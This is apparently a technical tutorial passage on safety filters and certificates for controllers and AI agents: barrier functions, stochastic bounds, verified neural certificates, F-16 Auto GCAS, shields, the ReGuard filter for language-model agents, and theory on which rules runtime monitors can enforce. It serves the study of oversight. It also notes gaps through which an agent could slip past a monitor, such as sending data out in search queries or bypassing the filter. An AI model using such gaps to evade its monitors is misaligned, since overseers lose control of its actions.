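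Suppose an agent may spend €100 in total. Let $x$ be the amount spent so far and $u$ the spending rate in euros per hour, and choose $h = 100 - x$ and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. Since $\dot h = -u$, the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ becomes $u \le 0.5(100 - x)$. At $x = 90$ the agent may spend at most €5 per hour, so the program cuts a proposed rate of €20 per hour to €5. At $x = 40$ the limit is €30 per hour, so the same proposal passes unchanged. If the agent has €10 left and always spends at the limit, it still has €3.68 after two hours and never quite reaches zero.

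This example shows how the formula works, but the agent hardly needs it because it can stop spending at any moment. Refusing any payment that would take its spending above €100 is just as safe. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls systems that stay safe when the controller does nothing "passively safe" and warns that many published demonstrations use them. Barrier functions matter more when the system has momentum, like a car, or when automatic charges keep arriving.

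### Discrete steps and random events

The ceiling of €5 per hour is safe only if the agent keeps updating it. If it spends at that rate for three hours without checking again, the total reaches €105. For an agent that acts in steps, the discrete-time version is a better fit:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that $h$ can then shrink no faster than $\rho^t h(s_0)$, which is never negative. With $\rho = 0.5$ and €10 left, the next payment can be at most €5. With $\rho = 0$, the rule only requires the total to stay within the limit. However, the constraint may no longer be linear in the action, which can make the optimisation much harder.

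When chance affects the next state, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. Let $B$ be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 on the failure set $F$, and does not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le B(s_t)$$

Then the probability of ever reaching $F$ is at most $B(s_0)$. To see why, suppose we start many runs at $s_0$ and stop each one if it fails. The average of $B$ over all runs never exceeds $B(s_0)$. Since $B$ is at least 1 for every failed run and never negative for the others, the share of failed runs cannot exceed $B(s_0)$. The value of $B$ along a run stopped this way is a non-negative *supermartingale*, and the bound is called Ville's inequality.

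For example, suppose charges and refunds raise or lower an account's total by €10 each week with equal probability. The account closes if the total falls to zero, and failure means reaching €100. The function $B = x/100$, where $x$ is the total in euros, stays the same on average. Starting from €20, the probability of failure is therefore at most 20%, which is also the exact probability in this case.

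This bound covers all future time, so if unbounded noise is certain to push a system out eventually, no valid $B$ can start below 1. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives a bound for $K$ steps instead. If $h$ never exceeds $M$ and its average next value is at least $\rho h(s_t)$, the probability of failure within $K$ steps is at most

$$1 - \frac{h(s_0)}{M}\rho^K$$

With $\rho = 0.999$ and the best possible start, $h(s_0) = M$, this is 9.5% for 100 steps but 63% for 1,000.

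A filter that ignores the noise and checks only the expected next state can overestimate safety. Suppose $h = 1 - z^2$ and the next $z$ has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At the average state, $h$ is 0.75, but the average of $h$ is 0.71. Cosner and colleagues' controllers correct for this gap.

Reinforcement learning may offer a way to find supermartingales. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) design rewards so that if a policy meets its specification with probability 1, its ordinary value function encodes a certificate of this. In one design, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in a target region, so with discount factor $\gamma$ its value $V$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference $1/(1-\gamma) - V$ is then never negative and falls on average until the agent reaches the region. These certificates also cover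 liveness requirements. They tested the method only on small grid worlds, where they could compute the values exactly. A value function learned by a neural network would still need checking.

### How to find a barrier

One way to construct a barrier function $h$ starts from a fallback policy, such as full braking. For each state, engineers calculate the smallest margin the system would reach under that policy and use it as $h$. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which this $h$ is a valid barrier. For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, the method gives $h = d - v^2/10$, whose safe set is the largest possible. The method works well when $h$ has a formula, but otherwise engineers have to simulate the fallback from every state of interest.

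If the dynamics are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial barrier by writing the required inequalities as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Language models can now propose barriers for a wider range of systems. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest a formula, then passes each condition to an automatic solver or to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A bad suggestion therefore wastes time but does not produce a false proof. For one two-variable system, the model proposed $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ together with a control policy. Solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth contained a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it ran out of time, so a language model wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt. Overall, *LLM2Cert* verified certificates for 81 of 105 stability and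 safety problems.

A *neural certificate* is a neural network trained to serve as $h$ or $B$. Training begins with sampled states and penalises the network wherever it violates a condition. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, that state becomes a new training example and training resumes. The process ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists or when time runs out.

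Verifying a neural barrier function is the bottleneck. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. It slows down sharply as networks grow. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into small regions and enclose the network and its slope between linear functions in each. If the pessimistic bound satisfies the barrier condition, the region is verified. If even the optimistic bound fails, the verifier has found a counterexample. In all other cases, it splits the region and checks the smaller pieces.

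For a network with two layers of 64 units, this took 1.7 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 seconds. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. But another network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and about three million regions, so network size alone does not determine the running time.

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified by far the largest systems. A network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables took 13 minutes, and a traffic model with 1,000 variables took 9. On another benchmark, two earlier methods worked with two variables but failed with three or more.

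The method requires a *monotone* system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step, and the failure set must consist of states that are too high. If the certificate also rises with every variable, its lowest and highest values over a box of states are at the bottom and top corners, so checking those two corners covers every state in the box. A spending total has this structure, since spending more today never lowers tomorrow's total, but a supplier's reaction to an email does not. Alavi and colleagues also assume monotonicity from prior knowledge and need a simulator they can query at any state.

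### Limited actuators and model error

The guarantee fails if no available action satisfies the barrier condition. Kim therefore distinguishes a *candidate* barrier, which only describes the states an engineer wants to allow, from a *valid* one, for which every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the condition. According to Kim, many papers propose a candidate and then apply a theorem that holds only for valid barriers.

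For the car, the distance $d$ to the wall is a candidate barrier but not a valid one, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the brakes cannot alter instantly. A common remedy is to enforce $v \le \gamma d$ by controlling the speed. To stay exactly on this limit, the car must brake at $\gamma v$. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a speed of 20 m/s, the limit applies 80 metres from the wall and requires braking at 5 m/s², the most the brakes can provide. With $\gamma = 1$, the car may still be doing 20 m/s at 20 metres. It would then have to brake at 20 m/s² to stay within the limit, so it crashes. The cautious setting makes the car brake earlier than necessary, because it could have kept its speed until 40 metres and still stopped in time.

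Kim measured the same trade-off with a simulated robot that had momentum, a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and ten obstacles to avoid. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision:

| Gain $\gamma$ | Top speed 1 m/s | Top speed 3 m/s | Top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 82% | 74% |

A simpler filter, which checked for collisions only a fiftieth of a second ahead, failed in 87–93% of trials. With no collisions in 100 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, so the zeros in the table do not prove that the low gains are valid.

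Lowering the gain does not always help. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that for one class of quadratic barriers, the condition can be met throughout the safe set either for every positive gain or for none. It also notes that several barriers may each be satisfiable alone but not together. An agent might have to spend at most €5 per hour to respect its budget and at least €8 per hour to pay a bill on time.

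The optimisation problem then has no solution. Many controllers add a slack variable, which lets them violate a constraint for a penalty, so that the program always returns an action. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that such methods lack guarantees of safety or stability. A controller can relax a performance goal in this way without harming safety, but if it relaxes the barrier condition, the safety proof no longer holds. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) instead tests whether a solution exists within the actuators' limits, so that the system can detect when it has lost its guarantee.

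An error in the model has a similar effect. Suppose the account in the spending example also incurs charges of up to €1 per hour that the model omits. The agent still obeys $u \le 0.5h$, but in the worst case the money left changes at the rate $-u - 1$. If the agent can obtain refunds as fast as the rule requires, the overrun never exceeds €2. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) establishes this kind of weaker guarantee, in which the system stays in a set somewhat larger than intended. If the agent cannot obtain refunds, the overrun has no such limit, because the charges continue after the agent stops spending.

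### Barriers that block useful actions

A valid barrier can still prevent an agent from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is heading for a point directly behind a round obstacle. As it approaches, the optimisation removes the part of its motion that leads into the obstacle. Because the robot is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, this removes all of its motion, and it stops permanently at the edge.

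*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that such resting points can be stable, in which case a small push doesn't free the system. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) changes the program to remove some, but not all, of these points on the edge. A payment agent that was similarly stuck would keep proposing the same oversized payment and never try splitting it or asking the user.

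A certificate can also cover too small a set. Cao and colleagues verify the safe set that the proposed formula defines, but do not try to enlarge it. For example, a correct proof that an agent is safe as long as it has spent less than €10 is of little use to someone with a €500 budget.

### Certificates checked only on samples

Suppose a learned barrier violates its condition in one part in 100,000 of the state space. A test on 100,000 random states would miss the violation 37% of the time. An agent may also visit that region far more often than random sampling does, especially if its policy has learned that the filter blocks less there. Cao and colleagues use sampling only to reject bad candidates quickly, and state that passing the sampling test gives no guarantee.

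Testing a condition at sampled states can prove that it holds everywhere if there is a limit on how much the tested quantity can change between samples. If the quantity changes by at most 3 per unit of distance and no state is more than 0.005 from a tested one, a margin of 0.015 at every tested state is enough. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) takes this approach. However, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. A method of this kind that Alavi and colleagues used for comparison needed a million samples for two variables.

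*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers a choice between proofs that hold over the whole domain and a more scalable method with a statistical guarantee. Statistical guarantees typically leave a small share of the space uncovered, as ConDR's did.

Certificates described as verified can fail a stricter check because some tools leave out a small area around the target state or accept small numerical errors. Cao and colleagues compared five earlier methods on 51 problems. At least one method succeeded on 19 of the problems under its own conditions, but only 11 of those certificates passed when the exact conditions had to hold.

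Adding a barrier to an agent's training gives weaker protection still. Kim trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles, with and without a penalty for violating a barrier condition, and ran 500 trials of each version. The penalty cut the collision rate from 19.4% to 15.6%. Training without the penalty but filtering the robot's actions at run time cut it to 10.8%, and using both methods cut it to 9.8%. The penalty only discourages unsafe actions, whereas the filter is designed to block them. The remaining collisions are consistent with the problems above, since the constraints from many obstacles can conflict and the robot updates its action only ten times a second.

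## Runtime filters that correct an agent's actions

In Kim's experiment, filters prevented more collisions than a training penalty did. Filters also allow a safety proof that does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the same proof covers a language model, a human pilot and a random number generator.

### One decision, step by step

A safety filter has three parts. The *fallback policy* is a backup behaviour, such as full braking. The *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe. The *intervention rule* determines what happens if it is not. Usually, the fallback policy takes over.

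Let $S_b$ be the set of states from which the fallback policy avoids failure forever. Each decision then runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$.
2. The monitor predicts the next state $f(s,a,w)$ for every disturbance $w$ that can occur.
3. If all of these states are in $S_b$, the agent's action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If any of them is outside $S_b$, the system carries out the fallback policy's action instead.

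A system that starts in $S_b$ never leaves it. The monitor allows the agent's action only if the next state is in $S_b$. Otherwise the fallback policy acts, and the next state is still in $S_b$ because the fallback policy can continue from there. This holds for any agent, provided every action passes through the filter.

The car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and its agent chooses an action every half second. Full braking is the fallback policy, so $S_b$ contains the states with $d \ge v^2/10$. At 60 metres from the wall, the agent proposes to hold the car's speed. That would leave the car at 50 metres, and it needs 40 to stop, so the filter allows the action. At 45 metres, the same proposal would leave only 35 metres, so the filter brakes instead. Half a second later, the car is 35.6 metres from the wall at 17.5 m/s and needs 30.6 metres to stop.

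A filter is *least restrictive* if it blocks only those actions that would make failure unavoidable. This requires the best possible fallback policy for avoiding failure, so that $S_b$ is the maximal safe set. The monitor can then use the sign of the safety value function. A weaker fallback policy makes the filter block more actions. If the fallback policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 80 metres, and the filter will intervene long before necessary.

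"Least restrictive" refers only to which actions the filter allows, so its corrections to the others can be larger than necessary. At 45 metres, half a second of braking at 2.5 m/s² would also have kept the car in the safe set, and the quadratic program used with barrier functions looks for such small corrections. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on these filters, that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and jolt passengers, especially if control passes rapidly back and forth. One remedy is a *latched* filter, which keeps the fallback policy in control until a release condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem.

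For complex systems, nobody can compute $S_b$ in advance. The filter can instead simulate the fallback policy from the predicted next state. It checks that the simulated run stays clear of failure for a limited time and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states where the system can safely remain. For a car, the backup set can consist of states where the car is standing still. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a safe place, and safe orbits for spacecraft. Simulating one policy from one state takes little compute even with many variables, so this approach avoids the curse of dimensionality. Its predictions become less accurate as the simulated run gets longer.

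### Simplex and ground-collision avoidance

The *Simplex architecture*, from the 1990s, pairs a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the system until a decision module detects an imminent violation and switches to the simple one. Engineers then have to verify only the decision module, the switch and the simple controller. This matters in commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means one failure in a billion flight hours. Test flights could not establish that rate for a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller, and see the filter as an addition to it.

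The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex filter in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. It has one fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The system continuously predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

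In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for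 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system can prevent 98% of these crashes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The saves are good evidence that the filter works in service, but they do not give a failure rate because the count leaves out any crashes that the system should have prevented and did not.

The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. By design, the system is inactive and offers no protection during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

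The designers had to quantify "do not interfere." In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these choices that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would have acted by then. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

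Pilots can turn the filter off, and they can also interrupt a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased the pilots' trust. An AI agent should not have such a switch, because the proof fails if the agent can bypass the filter. The agent's user might have one, and is likely to use it after many false alarms.

### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what actions do by trying them, and some may be disastrous. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed *shields* for this problem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

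One of their examples is the controller of a water tank. In a simplified version, the tank can hold 10 litres and must not overflow. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres a minute, and users draw 0 or 1 litre a minute. To limit wear, a valve that has just opened must stay open for three minutes. In the worst case the level rises by 6 litres in that time, so the shield permits opening the valve only when the tank contains 4 litres or less. If the valve opened at 5 litres, the tank would stay within its limit for two minutes but could overflow in the third.

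To compute the list of permitted actions, software combines a finite model of the environment with the specification. It then runs the backward procedure from the toy car example, treating the environment as an opponent. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses a definition in which the shield permits exactly the actions after which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.

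Recent tools make shields easy to compute for simulated worlds. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a grid world into a formal model with a single function call, then computes the shield once, before training starts. In one grid world where an adversary chases the agent, the shield handles escaping, so the agent only has to learn its task.

The function call works because programmers wrote the grid world, so its rules are available as code. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise assume that somebody has built an *abstraction*, a simplified finite model of the environment. Somebody could build one for a payment agent's spending total and backups, but nobody has one for its suppliers' behaviour. Researchers can estimate a model from an agent's logs, although this adds statistical uncertainty.

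### Predictive safety filters

A shield stores its answers in advance, whereas a *predictive safety filter* works them out as the system runs. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one to let any reinforcement-learning algorithm train on a system with hard limits. At every step it looks for a complete plan of $N$ actions. Without the terms for model uncertainty, the problem is

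$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = f(s_k,u_k),\quad s_k \notin F,\quad s_N \in C$$

where $a$ is the agent's proposal, $s_0$ is the present state and $C$ is the backup set. If some safe plan begins with $a$, then $u_0 = a$ and the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action that does begin a safe plan. The system executes only $u_0$ and keeps the rest of the plan in reserve. If the search finds nothing at the next step, the system follows the stored plan into the backup set.

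So the fallback policy changes from step to step, while Auto GCAS always flies the same manoeuvre. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a parked lorry. A filter that can only brake has to intervene at 40 metres. A predictive filter can let the car come closer if it finds a safe swerve into an empty lane. This flexibility is useful in motor racing, the test case of *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), because racing cars have to run close to their limits.

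The stored plan depends on the accuracy of the model that produced it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second optimisation problem with slack variables, which steers the system back towards states where the original problem is solvable, though the system may exceed its limits on the way.

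Old data causes similar problems. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) requires a filter to have recent state estimates with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A payment agent whose bank reports charges two days late would need a reserve large enough to cover the most that could have left the account in those two days.

### ReGuard: a filter for language-model agents

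Most guardrails for language models classify text and block whatever looks harmful. Bajcsy and Fisac argued in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) that generative AI needs filters that anticipate consequences. In one example, a chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user heats the wrong one. They later worked with Pandya and colleagues on ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

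In ReGuard's partially observed model, the agent reads text, such as the contents of a web page. It forms an internal representation $z$ from its recent observations and actions. The agent's action is also text, which the environment turns into a change in the world, for example by moving a steering wheel. The margin measures outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the price of everything in the shopping cart.

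Pandya and colleagues trained the filter by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with 1 billion parameters, small by 2025 standards. A language model writes one word fragment, or *token*, at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Training turns these scores into estimates of $Q(z,a)$, the smallest future margin if the agent chooses $a$ now and then does its best to avoid failure. The margin changes only when a message is complete, because single tokens do not affect the world. To keep the model from producing gibberish, training considers only tokens that were likely under the original model.

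The trained network supplies all the parts of the filter. The monitor is the sign of $Q$ for the agent's proposed action. If that value is not positive, the intervention rule switches to the fallback, which is the action with the highest $Q$. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card.

#### Driving without brakes

In the driving task, a simulated car moves at a constant speed past two obstacles. It can steer left, right or straight ahead, and it has to reach the end of the track without hitting anything or leaving the road. In the first test, the fallback policies controlled the car for the whole drive. The table compares ReGuard with a filter with access to the car's exact state, 2025-era models given only instructions, and a model trained on another language model's ratings of individual actions.

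| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's opinions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard received only a written description of the scene but came within eight percentage points of the filter that had access to the true state. The gap between ReGuard and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because ReGuard was trained on this task for 400,000 iterations, while GPT-5 had no training on it and almost no time to reason. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the result does not show that language models in general need this training.

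ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. Pandya and colleagues found that the monitor flagged only 56% of the proposals after which ReGuard's own fallback policy would have failed. This is far short of the guarantee that holds in theory for an exact value function. The monitor overestimated how well the fallback could recover. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It flagged 92% of the proposals from which it could not recover, but approved only 2% of those from which it could.

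#### Why looking one step ahead is too late

In a second test, the filters monitored other language models that drove the car. For comparison, Pandya and colleagues trained a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone. Agents protected by this combination did not reach the goal much more often than unprotected agents.

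For example, the car in the driving prompt travels at 10 m/s, has a turning radius of 12 metres and makes a decision every half second. If it is heading straight for the edge of the track, it must start turning at least 12 metres away. A monitor that checks only one step (5 metres) ahead raises no alarm until the edge is less than 5 metres away, which is too late for even a perfect driver to stay on the track.

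The monitor therefore has to account for what its fallback policy can do, as in the test for $S_b$ above. ReGuard learns the monitor and the fallback policy together. It had the highest success rate of the filters tested with each of the three driving models, although it was trained only with the smallest one.

#### When refusing is unsafe

Llama Guard has no recovery policy, so by default it stopped the car. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could crash, whereas a real car travelling at 10 m/s would keep moving if its driver refused to act.

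Refusal is a safe fallback only if the system stays safe while the agent does nothing. If the payment agent does nothing, it can miss a bill's deadline. An agent that is moving a website may have shut down the old server but not yet started the new one, so stopping then leaves the site offline. Hobbs and colleagues describe a *reversionary* controller, which takes over and finishes the job in a simpler way. For the payment agent, this could be a short program that pays approved bills on their due dates.

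*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists permission gates and sandboxes among the safeguards that apply when a software agent acts. A gate that can only block actions protects well against a payment to a stranger, because not paying does no harm, but it cannot finish or undo a task that is dangerous to leave half done.

#### Shopping and advice

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model ReGuard is based on succeeded with five (62.5%). With so few carts, the difference could be due to chance.

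The task does not need a learned filter either, because a few lines of code can keep removing the most expensive item until the total is below the budget. This works whenever five removals are enough. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can learn a spending limit from a web page's text, since other limits may not have such a simple rule.

In the third task, ReGuard could only give advice. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played a human driver, and ReGuard advised it when its intended action looked unsafe. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, computed by the filter that had access to the true state. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard timed its advice and persuaded the driver, but not whether it could work out the correct steering action itself.

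The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. But a fallback policy that works through a person cannot guarantee that the person will comply. A second simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of its runs still failed.

ReGuard also intervened in 62% of the steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. Real people might soon ignore advice that comes so often. The experiment could not measure this, because the simulated driver's instructions fixed how readily it followed advice.

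#### What the training requires

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for ReGuard, though they point to statistical methods that could certify a learned policy after training. They also note that the filter enforces one fixed specification and that training needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe. Many of the areas in which agents work have no such simulator. A user can lower the cap in the rule $p + r \le 500$ by changing one number, but giving ReGuard a new kind of limit would require training it again. Training took 150 hours for the shopping task.

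## Which limits a runtime check can enforce

Better training would make a filter like ReGuard more accurate, but no runtime check can enforce a limit that requires knowing what the agent will do later. Since the 1990s, computer security researchers have studied which limits runtime checks can enforce, and much of what they found applies to AI agents.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way. Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

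The monitor can observe only the steps that a single run of the program has taken so far. Because the program may halt at any moment, the monitor cannot allow an unacceptable beginning, even if later steps could correct it. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule the monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing else before delivering. It stops the seller as soon as he turns to other business. But it cannot make him deliver, because he can stop working.

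Runtime monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but the monitor can only stop the program, and time keeps passing after it does. The payment agent's Friday deadline has the same problem, because stopping the agent on Thursday would not pay the bill. Enforcing a deadline requires a fallback policy that can act.

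Other rules cannot be judged from a single run. Suppose an agent's emails must not reveal whether a certain file exists. Whether an email reveals this depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been absent, which the monitor cannot observe. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) solves a problem of this type by rewriting the program so that its directory listings omit the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it. It can therefore be better to withhold secret data from an agent than to inspect what the agent sends.

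Several stop-only monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, because stopping never breaks a rule of the type they enforce. They therefore cannot require incompatible actions, as barrier functions can.

Schneider's result assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant action. The second assumption can be hard to meet even for a simple rule such as "send no messages after reading a file". Schneider warns that some ways of sending messages may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For example, an agent with a web browser can send data in a search query as easily as in an email.

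### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more limits if it can also suppress actions and insert new ones. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. When a customer tries to take apples, the monitor holds the action back. If the customer then pays, the monitor releases both actions together. Otherwise, the customer doesn't get the apples. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

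A runtime monitor can enforce the liveness property "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding payments back. It reports each payment to the agent as complete but keeps it in a queue, and sends it to the bank only when the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, no money leaves the account.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to programs that run forever. It proves that, apart from a technical exception, an edit automaton that must preserve the agent's sequence of actions can enforce only renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

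Overlapping transactions can fail this test. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation and the agent acts in this order: pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but from the first payment onwards, at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that has to preserve the order of actions can therefore never safely release the queue. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for a program that opens and closes resources.

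The method also requires the monitor to simulate an action without carrying it out. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. Payments often present the same problem. If a supplier confirms only after the money arrives, no confirmation will come while the monitor holds the payment back. If the monitor releases the payment and the supplier does not confirm, the money has already been lost.

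Suppose the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it sees the next, and the program could produce any sequence of actions. In the 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues prove that every kind of monitor they study then enforces exactly the safety properties, so being able to suppress and insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more properties. Inserting actions can still make a safety rule less of a nuisance. For instance, a monitor can make a backup before the agent deletes a file instead of blocking the deletion.

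### What a gate can enforce exactly

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to language-model agents that use tools. Its running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. The assistant must never send personal data to an unapproved recipient, transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user has revoked its access.

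A *gate* looks at each proposed action before it takes effect, together with the history of actions already carried out. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray asks for two properties:

- A gate is *sound* if the actions carried out never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is *transparent* if it changes nothing when all the agent's proposals comply.

A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless, and transparency excludes it.

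Let $P$ be the set of runs that a rule permits, and let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that can continue into a permitted run. Ray's theorem states that, for nonempty $P$, a deterministic gate can be sound and transparent exactly when $P$ is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. In Ray's model, that memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a few stored values and some counters, such as one for each recipient.

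If $P$ is a safety property, a gate can enforce it by keeping track of the history and refusing any action that would take the history out of $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. For the other half of the proof, suppose $P$ is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run $x$ such that every finite beginning of $x$ can be continued into a permitted run. Let the agent propose the actions of $x$ one by one. At each step, the history plus the proposed action is also the beginning of some permitted run, so a transparent gate has to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole of $x$, and so is not sound.

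For the limit "every payment is eventually confirmed", $x$ is a payment followed by an endless sequence of other actions, none of which is a confirmation. Neither random decisions nor substituting one action for another helps the gate enforce this limit. Substitution can make blocking less disruptive, though, for example by saving a suspicious email as a draft instead of sending it.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the gate can correctly evaluate every predicate in the rule, such as whether an email contains personal data. The second is that a blocked action counts as no event, so blocking can never break a rule. The theorem therefore covers a cap on the agent's own payments, but not a bill with a deadline or a subscription that the provider collects without going through the gate. For those, the gate still needs a reserve like the $r$ in $p + r \le 500$, or a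 fallback policy.

### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

If the conditions in an agent's rule contradict each other, the rule can never block anything. Ray proves that no program can detect this mistake in every case when rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be compared with zero.

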